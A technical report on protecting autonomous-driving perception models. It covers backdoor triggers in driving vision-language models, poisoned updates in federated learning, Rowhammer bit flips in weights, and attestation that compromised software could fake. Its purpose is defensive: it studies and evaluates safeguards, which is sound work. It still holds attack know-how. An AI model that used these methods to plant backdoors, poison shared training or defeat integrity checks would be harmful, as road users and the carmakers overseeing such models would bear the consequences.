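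The remaining safeguard is testing before release, which can miss a rare trigger. Suppose a trigger appears in one picture in a million. A test with 100,000 random pictures has about a 10% chance of including it, and engineers would probably dismiss a single failure as an ordinary mistake. Good average scores don't rule out a hidden fault either. On the smaller DriveVLM model, the attack by Wang and colleagues (not the team behind the TrustZone tests) raised one measure of answer quality on clean inputs from 62.03 to as much as 65.48.

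Backdoors often respond to more than their exact trigger, which makes them easier for testers to find. In the BadDreamer tests, a rider in blue clothes set off the unsafe behaviour in 29.7% of cases and a yellow bicycle in 36.8%. In Ni and colleagues' worst case, the model recommended sudden braking for 3.7% of pictures without the trigger. A test that varies clothing, vehicles and roadside objects, and groups failures by what was in view, therefore has a better chance of finding a backdoor than a larger random test, though it cannot prove that a model has none.

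### Add-on weights and compressed versions

A LoRA add-on, the small set of extra weights that leaves the base model unchanged, can also change how a model behaves after it has passed these tests. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. LoRA stores two narrow tables of numbers and multiplies them to get the change to each weight. With tables 64 numbers wide, as Wang and colleagues used, the add-on has 524,288 weights for that layer, or about 3% as many.

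A small add-on file can hold a complete backdoor. Wang and colleagues left the original weights untouched, so a check of the base model alone would have found nothing wrong. If a supplier sends a carmaker an add-on for winter roads, the carmaker can't tell from the base model's signature and test results how the two will behave together.

Add-ons that are harmless alone can also cause failures when combined. Suppose a winter add-on lowers the toy detector's "upright shape" weight by 0.4, from 1.5 to 1.1. Our pedestrian then scores 0.99 − 0.40 = 0.59, which is still above the threshold of 0.5, so the add-on passes its test. A night add-on that also lowers the weight by 0.4 passes too. With both installed, the weight is 0.7, the score is 0.23 and the detector misses the pedestrian on a winter night. Doubling the strength of one add-on, which is often a number in a configuration file, would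 have the same effect. Five add-ons give 31 possible combinations, so the carmaker should decide which ones it will allow, test each of those as a separate model, and list the base, add-ons and settings in one signed manifest.

Compression changes the weights again. Suppose quantization rounds the toy detector's weights to multiples of 0.4, so that −2 stays the same but 1.5 becomes 1.6. A signpost that scores 0.32 for "upright shape" and 0 for "wheels" then rises from 0.48, just below the threshold, to 0.512, and the car may brake for it. An attacker who knows the rounding rule could choose weights that behave well before rounding and badly after it. Repeating the conversion, as Liu and Tsai did with language models, can show that nobody tampered with it, but not that the compressed model behaves like the original.

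Distillation may do more to remove a backdoor, because the student model learns from the teacher's answers rather than its weights. If none of the training pictures contain the trigger, the training data won't include the teacher's harmful answer to it. But the student can still copy the teacher's ordinary mistakes. If the developers start the student from another borrowed model, that model needs its own checks. None of the driving tests in the table shows whether distillation or quantization would remove its backdoor.

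The carmaker should test the final compiled file on the type of chip used in the vehicle and compare its answers on each picture with the full-size model's, because average accuracy can hide a large difference. If both versions find 98% of 10,000 pedestrians, each misses 200, and in the worst case the version in the car misses 200 people whom the full-size model found.

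## Can cars improve a shared model without one of them corrupting it?

A carmaker can test a model only on the scenes it has on file, but its customers' cars encounter far more. Federated learning trains the model on those scenes without the carmaker collecting the images. Each car trains its own copy of the model and sends back only the changes to the weights, which the carmaker combines into the next version. Our Norwegian pedestrian detector could learn this way from a snowstorm in Tromsø that no engineer ever sees. The drawback is that every participating car has some influence over the weights in all the others.

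### One round of training

The carmaker's server starts a round by sending the current model to a group of cars. Each car trains its copy on its own pictures, perhaps while it is charging, and returns an update, the list of changes to the weights. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the shared model and begins the next round. Kumar, Ebbrecht and colleagues (2024), in *SecFedDrive*, give the usual formula, in which cars with more pictures count for more:

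new weight = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n_K w_K) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K)

K is the number of cars, w₁ is the first car's version of the weight, and n₁ is the number of pictures that car trained on. The toy detector's weight for "upright shape" was 1.5. Suppose three cars return 1.52, 1.55 and 1.49, which are changes of 2, 5 and −1 hundredths. If each car used 100 pictures, the average change is 2 hundredths and the new weight is 1.52. If the second car instead used 300 pictures, the average change is (200 + 1,500 − 100) ÷ 500 = 3.2 hundredths.

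The formula uses the picture count that each car reports. If the third car falsely claims 10,000 pictures, the average change becomes −0.8 hundredths, so one car reverses the direction of the training. The carmaker can prevent this by capping the count or by giving every car the same influence.

### Who trains this way today

The carmakers' programmes with the clearest public descriptions, Volkswagen's and BMW's, collect pictures centrally. Both need the customer's consent and a trigger such as emergency braking. According to BMW's *Data protection notice on the collection of video data*, its programme has a start date of 1 April 2026 in Germany, with other European countries to follow. BMW's cars save up to 120 seconds of video per event, obscure faces and number plates as far as they can, and send the video encrypted.

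In federated learning no engineer can look at a picture and correct its label, so the car has to find the correct label itself. Vinnova's *DART2* describes a Swedish project, running until June 2027, that tries to get around this by combining federated learning with self-supervised learning, which needs no labels. The project brings together the research institute RISE, the driving-software company Zenseact and NVIDIA's federated-learning team. AI Sweden describes a related project that uses the development fleet of Zenseact and Volvo Cars, not customers' cars.

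Federated learning is already in production between data centres. NVIDIA's *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training* describes a system with two participants in different countries and a server in Japan. The company built it because privacy laws restrict the export of driving data. The system has run for over a year and produced a dozen models, most of them at least as good as models trained in one country. One US model recognised a road sign only as a whole, while the federated version also recognised the numbers 80 and 12 on it. The server takes updates from one participant at a time instead of averaging them. A system with two known participants avoids most of the security problems of a system with half a million privately owned cars.

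Solooki writes in *From Pilot to Production* that most federated-learning work in transport is still at the pilot stage and rarely reaches production across a fleet. His employer sells federated-learning systems, so he has a reason to stress the difficulty, but a broader review is consistent with his claim. *Always Evolving* (2026) examined 61 studies of federated learning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on industrial devices, not only cars. Of these, 66% relied on simulation and 18% ran on real hardware.

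Solooki also argues that fleets produce too much data to collect centrally, but uploading a large model can cancel out the savings from keeping that data in the car. If our detector takes up 10 GB, a car that takes part in 200 rounds uploads 2,000 GB. A carmaker would probably have to train a much smaller model this way, or only a LoRA add-on.

### Proving that an update comes from a car

An attacker who could create fake identities for cars could outvote the real ones. Each car therefore needs a private key, which its hardware security module can hold, and a certificate from the carmaker. The server sends the model with a round number, and the car signs its update together with that number. This lets the server detect replayed updates, much as the changing number in Uptane's version reports does. The server also accepts only one update from each car per round.

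Kumar and colleagues name three sources of poisoned data: a spoofed participant, an attacker who changes data in transit, and an insider who manipulates the training data. Signatures block the first, and they block the second once the car has signed its update. They don't block the insider, who has a genuine key. In a fleet, the insider may be a car's owner. Kühnapfel and colleagues reported that they could extract the key that identifies a Tesla board to the company's servers, so an owner with similar skills could sign any update he liked. Malicious software could do the same in thousands of cars without their owners' knowledge.

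Attestation helps a little because it can show that the car ran the approved training program. But that program learns from whatever the camera records, including staged scenes. A dirty lens or a wrong label can also produce a harmful update without an attacker.

### Adding numbers without reading them

The pictures stay in the car, but an update can still reveal something about them. In the earlier training example, the weight for "upright shape" changed by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.045. Anyone who knows the step size of 0.1 and the error of 0.5 can divide 0.045 by both to recover the score of 0.9. From the changes to millions of weights, an attacker may reconstruct parts of the picture.

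Secure aggregation prevents this by letting the server learn the total of the updates but not any single one. Our three cars have updates of 2, 5 and −1. Each pair of cars first agrees on a secret number, called a mask, perhaps with the kind of key exchange that Tesla uses for its weights. Cars 1 and 2 share the mask 30, cars 1 and 3 share 45, and cars 2 and 3 share 10. In each pair, the lower-numbered car adds the mask and the other subtracts it. All the arithmetic is modulo 100, so the cars and the server add or subtract 100 until the result lies between 0 and 99.

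| Car | Update | Masks | Number it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | + 30 + 45 | 77 |
| 2 | 5 | − 30 + 10 | −15, which becomes 85 |
| 3 | −1 | − 45 − 10 | −56, which becomes 44 |

The server adds 77, 85 and 44 to get 206, which becomes 6. This is the true total, 2 + 5 − 1, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. The server divides 6 by 3 and raises the weight by 2 hundredths without knowing any car's unmasked update.

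Cars often lose their connection, and then the masks no longer cancel. If car 3 drives into an underground garage before it sends its number, the server gets 77 + 85 = 162, which counts as 62, although the two remaining updates add up to 7. The difference of 55 comes from car 3's two masks. In practical versions, each car gives the others pieces of its secrets in advance, so that if it drops out, enough of the other cars can together restore the missing masks. The groups also have to be large, because if cars 1 and 3 tell the server their updates, it can subtract both from the total of 6 and find that car 2's update was 5.

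Homomorphic encryption achieves something similar by letting the server calculate with encrypted numbers. The toy RSA key of 33 and 3 shows the principle for multiplication. It encrypts 2 as 8 and 3 as 27. The server multiplies 8 by 27, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 18, which the private key 7 decrypts to 6. Averaging needs addition, so designers use other schemes, such as CKKS, which works with encrypted decimal numbers. Someone other than the server has to hold the private key, or the server could decrypt every update. As with protecting weights, the drawback is extra computing and communication, which *Secure Distributed Learning for CAVs* (2025) describes as a major challenge for federated learning.

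### The poisoned update behind the mask

Suppose that car 3 is dishonest and wants to raise the weight by 40 hundredths. It applies its masks correctly and sends 40 − 45 − 10 = −15, which becomes 85. The server receives 77, 85 and 85, and the total is 47. Car 2 sent the same number with an honest update of 5, so the server can't tell from the messages which car, if any, is dishonest.

A total of 47 might look odd from three cars, but among 1,000 cars the same update would change the average by only 0.04 hundredths, and the server would probably miss it. The secrecy that protects honest drivers also hides the attacker's update, a difficulty Kumar and colleagues mention too.

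One solution is to divide the server's work between companies that do not share what they know. Car 3 could split its 40 into 73 and 67, which add up to 140, or 40 after dropping the hundreds, and send one part to each company. Neither part reveals anything alone, but the companies can jointly check the update by exchanging masked results. Engineers call this multiparty computation. In *An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications*, Mia and Amini (2025) measured how much time and messaging such checks add for a small traffic-light model. Fifty rounds took 4.05 hours with plain averaging. With a check called FLTrust, they took 13.99 hours and about 14 times as many messages. These times are for the fastest protocol they tried, run on a single computer.

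### Ways to limit a dishonest car

Suppose five cars send the values 2, 5, −1, 3 and 40, and the last car is dishonest. The plain average is 9.8, but the average for the four honest cars is 2.25.

The server could limit the size of an update. With a limit of 6, it cuts the update of 40 to 6, and the average is 3. This doesn't require most cars to be honest, but the damage grows with the share of dishonest cars, and each of them can send an update as large as the limit in every round. If the server can't read the updates, each car has to apply the limit to itself, which a dishonest car won't do.

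A proof that the update is within bounds solves that problem. The car first sends a sealed copy of its update that it cannot change later. It then proves that the sealed number lies between −6 and 6 and that its masked message contains the same number. The server learns nothing else about the update. Car 3 could not produce such a proof for 40, but it could for 6, because the proof does not show whether the number came from honest training. The proof also takes extra computing for models with billions of weights.

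The median, the middle value when the server sorts the updates, is 3 in our example. A trimmed average that drops the highest and lowest values gives (2 + 3 + 5) ÷ 3 = 3.33. The server calculates the median or trimmed average separately for each weight. Dishonest cars that work together can still bias the result by sending values that don't stand out. If the honest cars send 2, −1 and 3, their median is 2, but two dishonest cars that both send 5 can raise it to 3.

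Reputation schemes give each car a score based on its earlier updates and reduce the influence of cars with low scores. They can catch a car that misbehaves a little in every round, but an attacker may behave well for months before sending a harmful update. These schemes also require the carmaker to link every update to a car over a long period. BMW, by contrast, deletes the vehicle identification number soon after receiving its cars' videos.

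| Method | Share of dishonest cars it can tolerate | Must the server read each update? | Effect on an honest car with unusual data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size limit | No fixed maximum; the damage grows with the share | Yes, unless the car supplies a proof | Its large update counts for less |
| Proof of bounds | The same as for the size limit | No | It has to shrink its update before sending it |
| Median | Less than half | Yes, unless several companies share the check | It has little influence |
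| Trimmed average | No more than the share dropped at each end | Yes, unless several companies share the check | The server may discard its value |
| Reputation score | Depends on the scheme; many compare each car with the majority | Usually | Its score may fall because it differs from the others |

Dishonest cars can form the majority in a training round even when most of the fleet is honest. If a quarter of the fleet is dishonest and each round uses five random cars, this happens in about one round in ten. With 20 cars a round, it happens in about 0.4% of rounds. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) proposes a filter that excludes updates far from the majority, but acknowledges that the filter guarantees nothing once the attackers exceed its threshold.

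### Traffic lights with five hostile cars out of twenty

Mia and Amini tested 14 ways of combining updates against seven poisoning attacks. They divided LISA, a set of American traffic-light pictures, unevenly among 20 simulated cars, five of which were hostile, and trained a small network for 200 rounds. Plain averaging was 99.74% accurate without an attack and about 98% or higher under six of the attacks, probably in part because several of them target more elaborate methods. In the seventh, the hostile cars planted a backdoor and enlarged their updates, and plain averaging's accuracy fell to 51.30%. Accuracy under that attack was 99.44% with the trimmed average, 98.99% with the median, and 99.73% with SignGuard, which filters updates by their size and by how many weights they raise or lower.

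Two methods that use reputation or past updates, CONTRA and FoolsGold, scored only 51.20% even when every car was honest. The values 51.20%, 45.88% and 2.92% recur among the low scores and add up to exactly 100%, a pattern the paper does not discuss. Presumably, the test pictures contain red, green and yellow lights in those proportions, and each failed model gave the same answer to every picture.

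If so, the high scores should also be read with some caution, because a model that missed every light of the rarest colour could still score 97.08%. For the backdoor attack, the results give only overall accuracy and not how often the trigger worked, so a method with 99% accuracy may have kept the backdoor. The network was also very simple, with two main layers. *FedPylot* (2024) says that federated-learning studies for vehicles typically use models that are outdated or unsuited to real-time vision.

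### Braking with two hostile agents out of ten

*Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that control braking and acceleration instead of recognising objects. The researchers built a highway simulator from drone recordings of a road in Baltimore. Ten agents, two of them hostile, learned in the simulator by trial and error to avoid hitting the car in front or being hit from behind. The researchers then measured how often the shared model avoided a collision in more than 50,000 simulated scenarios.

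| Attack | Plain average | Median | Trimmed average | SecApp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random | 14.25% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MinSum | 10.29% | 13.77% | 100% | 100% |
| "A little is enough" | 11.48% | 10.17% | 23.17% | 100% |
| Adaptive | 14.49% | 11.49% | 7.11% | 100% |

The median and the trimmed average stopped the crude random attack but failed against attackers who kept their updates close to the honest ones, even though only a fifth of the agents were hostile. An honest majority is therefore not enough to make these methods safe. Honest updates vary widely in trial-and-error learning, which makes hostile ones harder to detect.

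SecApp, the researchers' own method, keeps an update only if more than half of all the updates lie within a set distance of it, and picks the one closest to the centre of those that remain. It then averages the updates whose distance from the previous round's result is at most a chosen multiple of the central update's distance. It prevented every collision in the tests even with four hostile agents out of ten, but performed much worse once more than half were hostile.

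A multiple of 10 worked against all eight attacks in that test, but four attacks succeeded with a multiple of 1 and two with 100. Without an attack, every value gave a perfect score, so a carmaker could choose a bad one and not find out until somebody attacked. The paper also proves that training with SecApp converges if fewer than half the agents are hostile, meaning that it settles at a point where small changes to the weights bring no further improvement. This does not guarantee that the car will brake in time.

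SecApp has to read each update, so it doesn't work with ordinary secure aggregation. It also compares every pair of updates, which takes 45 comparisons for ten agents and about 125 billion for 500,000 cars. Zhang and colleagues suggest an approximate search for large fleets.

The older test by Kumar and colleagues shows that a single attacker may be enough to corrupt a shared model. They trained a steering model with ten participants on recorded and simulated driving. One hostile participant planted a backdoor that worked 93.58% of the time, while the model's error on one set of pictures fell slightly, from 0.107 to 0.097. Their defence reduced the backdoor's success to about 2%, even with five hostile participants. But part of the defence checks pictures inside each car before training, and an owner who controls the car's software could skip that check.

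All three studies simulated federated learning. Some used pictures from real roads, but none trained a model across real cars, which lose connections and have limited computing power. Attackers made up 10% to 50% of the participants in these studies, which is high for a whole fleet. Controlling 20% of a fleet of 500,000 would mean compromising 100,000 cars, which is plausible only if malicious software spreads through the fleet.

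### Honest cars from unusual places

An attacker needs fewer cars to corrupt a model trained by a small regional group. If the carmaker trains a winter add-on with 40 cars in the far north of Norway, eight hostile cars make up 20% of the group, the same share that defeated the median in Zhang and colleagues' test.

The carmaker could train with the whole fleet instead, but then the northern cars become the outliers. In the dark months, a car there may meet pedestrians visible only by their reflectors and send an update of 20 when most cars send between −1 and 5. A trimmed average drops the 20 whether it comes from this car or from an attacker, so the shared model learns little from cars on the roads it has the least data on.

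Even a good filter such as SecApp wrongly rejected 2.5% of honest agents when there was no attack, and between 0.4% and 3.8% under attack. If 500,000 cars took part, 2.5% would be 12,500 cars. The errors matter because they are likely to fall repeatedly on cars with unusual surroundings, rather than on different cars each time. FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes from its own trusted pictures, so it doesn't need an honest majority. But if those pictures come from Germany in summer, it will probably also undervalue updates from the northern cars.

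The defence by Kumar and colleagues has the same problem with single pictures. It removes any picture that differs too much from the one before, and they admit that it could misclassify a squirrel running across the road as an attack. A child running out from behind a parked car could cause the same error.

A rejected update contains no pictures that an engineer could check to see whether the car was hostile or just driving in the far north. The carmaker could ask the driver for consent to upload a few of the pictures used to produce the update, as BMW does after an emergency-braking warning. It could also keep its own pictures from each region and test the combined model on them before signing it. A poor result on the northern pictures would show that the filter had removed too much, but a backdoor with an unknown trigger could still go undetected.

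## Is the model that is running still the one that was installed?

When the car starts, the perception computer copies the detector's weights from storage into working memory. The weights stay there throughout the journey and can change long after the check at installation.

Such changes can happen when an ageing memory cell or a particle from space flips a bit, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Malicious software that controls the computer can also overwrite the weights. An attacker may even flip bits that he has no permission to write, through an effect called Rowhammer. Ordinary memory (DRAM) stores each bit as an electric charge. When a program activates one row of memory cells many times in quick succession, charge leaks from neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip.

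### How much damage one bit can do

The damage depends on which bit flips. A common 16-bit format stores a weight as one bit for the sign, five for the exponent, which sets the scale, and ten for the digits. If the last digit bit of the toy detector's weight for "upright shape" flips, the weight rises from 1.5 to about 1.501, and the pedestrian still scores 0.95. If the sign bit flips, the weight becomes −1.5, the score falls to −1.75 and the detector misses him. Flipping the top exponent bit can be worse, since it turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768.

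In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) report the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 workstation GPU. They found eight bits they could flip and tried four on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two of the four fell on the top exponent bit of a weight, and a single such flip cut every model's accuracy to about 0.1% or less. The other two fell on mantissa bits and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight, but the average accuracy loss already exceeded 99% after eight attempts. Earlier attackers searched the weights for bits to flip, and *BitFlipScope* (2025) cites one such attack that needed 13 flips to reduce a ResNet-18 classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%.

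*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) found that flipping as many as 100,000 random sign bits often did not consistently reduce a classifier's accuracy. Deliberately chosen flips did far more damage, especially near the input. In one small network, a single flip in the first ten layers cut accuracy by 93.9%, while one in the last ten layers cut it by 0.01%. One or two flips also ruined two object detectors, Mask R-CNN and YOLOv8-seg, which are closer to our pedestrian detector than a classifier is. The attack assumes the attacker can already write to the weights.

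Quantization to eight bits limits how far a bit flip can move a weight, because an 8-bit weight can take only 256 values. If neighbouring values are 0.02 apart, a flip moves the weight by at most 128 × 0.02 = 2.56. But quantized models keep a few numbers at higher precision, including biases, the constants that a layer adds to its sums. If a 32-bit bias has steps of 0.001, one high-order flip can move it by more than 1,000. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) targets these numbers on a desktop computer with an Intel processor, current software and the usual built-in protection against Rowhammer. The attack requires the model's layout but not its weights, so encrypting the weights file would not prevent it.

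| Test | Model | Hardware | Flipped bits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, *GPUHammer* | ResNet50, 16-bit | NVIDIA A6000 GPU, error correction off | 1 | 80.26% to 0.02% |
| Galil and colleagues | ResNet-50, 32-bit | None; changed the stored weights directly | 2 | 99.8% lower than before |
| Abumandour and colleagues | ResNet18, 8-bit | Intel desktop | 11.7 on average | 95.9% to 9.3% |
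| Abumandour and colleagues | ResNet50, 8-bit | Intel desktop | 9.7 on average | 96.1% to 21.6% |

The first two tests used pictures from 1,000 classes, and the last two used pictures from ten. Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so the model that scored 9.3% had become no better than guessing.

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that can repair one flipped bit in each small group and detect two. NVIDIA recommends it as the main defence, and it would have stopped the 2025 attack. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports flipping far more bits than that attack did, on four workstation GPUs, sometimes two or three in one group. With error correction on, the new attack caused about one unrepairable error an hour on the A6000, and each error stopped every program on the GPU until a reset. In a car, the detector would stop working instead of giving wrong answers. Three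 flips in one group can also escape detection.

### From workstations to cars

None of these studies tested a vehicle computer, and there appears to be no public demonstration of a comparable attack on one. The results vary too much between chips to assume such an attack would work on a vehicle computer. The 2025 attack produced no flips on a laptop GPU or a data-centre GPU, and the 2026 attack failed on newer GPUs and on other types of memory.

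Many vehicle computers use low-power memory similar to that in phones, and researchers have flipped bits in this type of memory. Lin and colleagues cite tests in which it took about 4,800 activations of a row to flip a bit in one kind of low-power memory, compared with the 12,300 they measured on the A6000. A car's memory could therefore be just as vulnerable.

The attacker also has to run a program on the computer that holds the model. He can rent time on a shared cloud server, but in a car he would first have to compromise an app or another supplier's software. If that gave him control of the operating system, he could usually overwrite the weights without Rowhammer, so the technique would help him most if he controlled only a minor program. Ordinary hardware errors can also corrupt the weights, so a carmaker has reason to check them in memory even if Rowhammer is never used against a car.

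### Rehashing the weights while the car drives

The most direct check is to rehash the weights in memory and compare the result with the signed value. With a hash tree, the car can do this block by block. The hashes are of the compiled model, since that is the version in memory.

Suppose the computer checks a random 1% of the weights each second. One altered block has a 99% chance of being missed by each check, so its chance of being missed by n checks is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 1% when n reaches 459. The computer therefore needs 459 seconds, or just over seven and a half minutes, for a 99% chance of checking the altered block. At 50 km/h, the car travels 6.4 km in that time. If the computer instead works through the model in order, it checks every block within 100 seconds, during which the car travels 1.4 km.

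Malicious software can predict a fixed order, so it could alter a block just after its check and restore it 99 seconds later, before the next check. The computer can avoid this by still checking every block once per sweep, but in a new secret order each time. The attacker then can't tell when a block will be checked, although the gap between checks can reach 199 seconds if the block comes first in one sweep and last in the next.

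Hashing 1% of a 10 GB model, or 100 MB, takes 50 milliseconds at 2 GB a second. Spoczynski and Melara claim that their GPU method needs less than a millisecond per gigabyte. That would require reading more than 1,000 GB a second, which is roughly the full memory speed they give for a GPU. The driving model also has to read from that memory.

Checking the most dangerous numbers more often would make sense. In the image models that Abumandour and colleagues attacked, everything outside the 8-bit weights made up between 0.2% and 9.7% of the stored bits. A car could rehash that part every second and the rest less often. But choosing what to check based on past attacks is risky. The same paper argues that one published defence, HASHTAG, would miss their attack because it hashes only the layers that earlier attacks targeted.

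A hash reveals any change in the blocks it covers, however small. It misses changes that appear and disappear between checks, faults the model already had when the carmaker signed it, and changes outside the weights. *ObfusBFA* (2025) describes attacks that flip bits in the model's program code or in the libraries it uses without altering any weights.

### Test pictures with known answers

Fixed test inputs can reveal some of those other faults. Before release, the engineers run the signed model on, say, 20 pictures, using the same type of chip as the car, and store the outputs. The car then replaces one camera picture with a test picture every ten seconds, and so completes the set in 200 seconds. If our pedestrian is in the set and his score changes from 0.95 to −1.75, something is wrong with the weights, the code, the settings or the chip.

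The comparison has to use the full output scores. A car that compared only the final answers would miss a drop from 0.95 to 0.55, since both scores give the answer "pedestrian". The comparison may also have to allow for small rounding differences, and that tolerance could hide a small change to a weight.

How well a test with fixed pictures works depends on how many pictures the fault affects. If the fault changes the output for half of all pictures, a set of 20 will almost certainly reveal it. If it affects only 1% of pictures, the chance of detecting it is 18%. Abumandour and colleagues did not try this test, but their measurements suggest that it would easily find the most damaging bit flips. In ResNet18, a typical flip in the high-precision numbers changed 54% of the model's internal values by more than a tenth and lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points. A typical flip in the 8-bit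 weights changed 1% of those values by that much and did not affect accuracy.

A related defence, DeepDyve, uses a smaller second model to check each answer. In tests, it raised false alarms on 9% of pictures in normal use. After 20 bit flips in each model, it flagged more than 96% of them. DeepDyve responds to an alarm by running the main model again, which did not help because the weights were still corrupted. A car would have to reload the weights from the signed file.

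A backdoor is much harder to find this way, and *ObfusBFA* describes attacks that use bit flips to plant one. If flipped bits gave the toy detector the sticker backdoor from the earlier example, test pictures without the sticker would still produce exactly the same outputs. Rehashing the weights would reveal the change.

### A signed report to the carmaker

Both checks can run entirely inside the car, but the carmaker may want proof of the result. Uptane's version reports don't provide this proof, because they contain the hash of the installed file, not of the weights in memory. A car could send a correct version report while running an altered model.

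To get an attestation of the running model, the server sends the car a new random number. The car hashes the weights in memory and signs the hash together with that number, so the car can't reuse an old report. The server then compares the hash with the hash recorded for that model version and chip.

The carmaker can then notice that 300 cars have the same altered hash, which no single car could discover. But the report can't reveal a change that the measurement missed, and it describes only the moment of measurement. If a car stops reporting, malicious software may be blocking the messages, or the car may have no signal in an underground garage.

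### Combining reports from 100 ECUs

A car can have more than 100 ECUs. In Uptane, the main computer bundles their signed reports, so the bundle grows with each one. Tangade, Pambhar and colleagues (2026), in *zk-ScalHard*, propose sending a single zero-knowledge proof instead, which convinces the server that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Their example car has four zones of 25 ECUs:

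1. Each ECU sends its zone controller an authentication code. The secret behind the code comes from tiny manufacturing differences in the chip, so the ECU doesn't have to store a key.
2. The zone controller proves that the 25 codes combine to the expected value. It includes a new number from the central computer to prevent replays.
3. The central computer verifies the four proofs and creates one proof for the whole car.
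4. The carmaker's server verifies that proof.

The final proof is 809 bytes, compared with 98.6 KB for Uptane's bundle. The server verified the proof in 2.1 seconds and the bundle in 15.47 seconds. Each zone controller needed about 4.2 seconds to prepare its own proof. These times all come from a simulation on a laptop.

For one car, the reduction in data hardly matters, because 98.6 KB takes 0.08 seconds to send at 10 megabits per second. For 500,000 cars, one round of reports would shrink from 49 GB to 0.4 GB. Whether the design saves time is doubtful. Tangade and colleagues compared zk-ScalHard with Uptane's reference software, which is written in Python and took about 0.15 seconds per signature. Optimised software usually takes well under a millisecond, so it could verify 100 ordinary signatures faster than zk-ScalHard verifies its single proof.

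The design assumes that each chip can reproduce its secret reliably, that the ECUs report truthfully, and that the factory erases the random numbers used to set up the proofs, since anyone who kept them could forge proofs. It authenticates the ECUs when the car requests an update, so a carmaker that wanted to check running models would have to add a fresh hash of the weights in memory.

The server can determine only whether the whole car passed. This protects the owner's privacy, but the carmaker can't tell whether the pedestrian detector or a window controller failed. Uptane's Director would still need the list of versions to choose updates.

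Tangade and colleagues argue that a compromised central computer could not forge the zones' proofs, because it doesn't have the zone controllers' secrets, but they did not test this. The final proof covers only 518 equations, whereas verifying four proofs of this type inside another proof normally takes many thousands. The central computer may therefore verify the four zones' proofs separately, before it makes the final proof. If so, malicious software could skip that step and report that all four zones had passed.

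### When the reporting computer is compromised

Suppose malicious software controls the perception computer's operating system and has changed the weight for "upright shape" from 1.5 to 0.5. The server requests a new report. If the operating system measures the model, the malicious software can skip the measurement and supply the hash of the genuine model, which it finds in the signed manifest. Moving the signing key to an HSM doesn't solve this, because the HSM will sign whatever hash the main processor sends. The server receives a valid signature, the right hash and the right random number while the car still runs the altered model and misses pedestrians.

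For the report to be true, the measuring code has to run where the malicious software can't change it, and the key must sign only that code's results. The code also has to read the memory that the neural-network processor is using. Otherwise, the attacker could leave a genuine copy of the model elsewhere in memory for the code to hash.

A security program with administrator rights is not separate enough. In the *GPUThor* tests, Lin and colleagues took full control of the host computer by flipping bits in GPU memory, even with error correction on. According to Medam and Bruce, a dedicated security processor can remain trustworthy even when the main processor is fully compromised. However, it may be too slow to hash 10 GB regularly, and in some designs it may be unable to read the GPU's memory.

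A trusted execution environment on the main chip is faster, but it relies on secure boot and, as Medam and Bruce point out, shares hardware with ordinary software. A carmaker can combine the two. The HSM verifies the measuring code at start-up, the code hashes the weights inside the trusted environment, and the HSM lets only that code use the reporting key.

The test pictures need the same separation, because a compromised computer could recognise them and return the stored answers. A different ECU should insert the pictures into the camera stream and store the correct outputs where the computer being tested cannot read them.

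Even this arrangement is weaker against the car's owner. If it relied on a key like the Tesla board's identity key, which Kühnapfel and colleagues were able to extract, an owner with similar skills could extract the key and use a laptop to sign a report that would pass verification while the car ran a different model.

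## How is drift noticed when no one supplies the right answers?

A model can become less accurate as the roads change, even though its weights stay the same and the car passes every one of these integrity checks. In a data centre, engineers would notice this drift by comparing the model's answers with correct labels, but nobody labels the pictures a car takes on the road. When our Norwegian detector overlooks a pedestrian in a snowstorm, its output is the same as for an empty street. The carmaker therefore has to rely on indirect signs, whose usefulness depends on what has changed.

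### Snow, cyclists and a new road marking

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines three kinds of change using probabilities. Here x is an input, such as a picture, and y is the right answer for it.

The first snow of the winter changes p(x), the mix of pictures the camera takes, but not p(y|x), the right answer for a given picture, since a person in the snow is still a person. Engineers call this covariate shift. Hodge and colleagues also list faults such as a blurred camera, and cars driven on roads they were not designed for, such as a US-market car in Britain.

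Label shift is a change in p(y), how often each answer occurs, while p(x|y), how the pictures look for a given answer, stays the same. For example, if a city builds cycle lanes, cyclists might appear in 6% of pictures instead of 2%, but individual cyclists look the same as before.

Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), which means that the right answer for the same input changes. Suppose the Norwegian road authority introduces a new bus-lane marking that looks exactly like an older marking with another meaning. The pictures are the same as last week, but the lane model's answer is now wrong.

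A car can detect changes in its inputs without labels, because it has the pictures. It can also use the model's own answers to estimate changes in how often something appears. Suppose the detector recognises 90% of cyclists and reports a cyclist in 1% of the pictures that contain none. When cyclists are in 2% of pictures, it reports them in 0.9 × 2% + 0.01 × 98% = 2.78% of pictures. If it starts reporting them in 6.34%, the true share is (6.34% − 1%) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01) = 6%. The estimate is accurate only while the 90% and the 1% still hold, and snow would probably change both.

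If only the right answers change, the pictures and the model's outputs stay the same, so no test of them can detect the drift. Such cases are probably rare, because a new marking usually looks new as well. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, notes that label drift also rarely occurs alone. It reports that because the right answers are often unavailable, engineers track changes in the inputs and the model's predictions instead of measuring accuracy directly.

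### Comparing live pictures with stored ones

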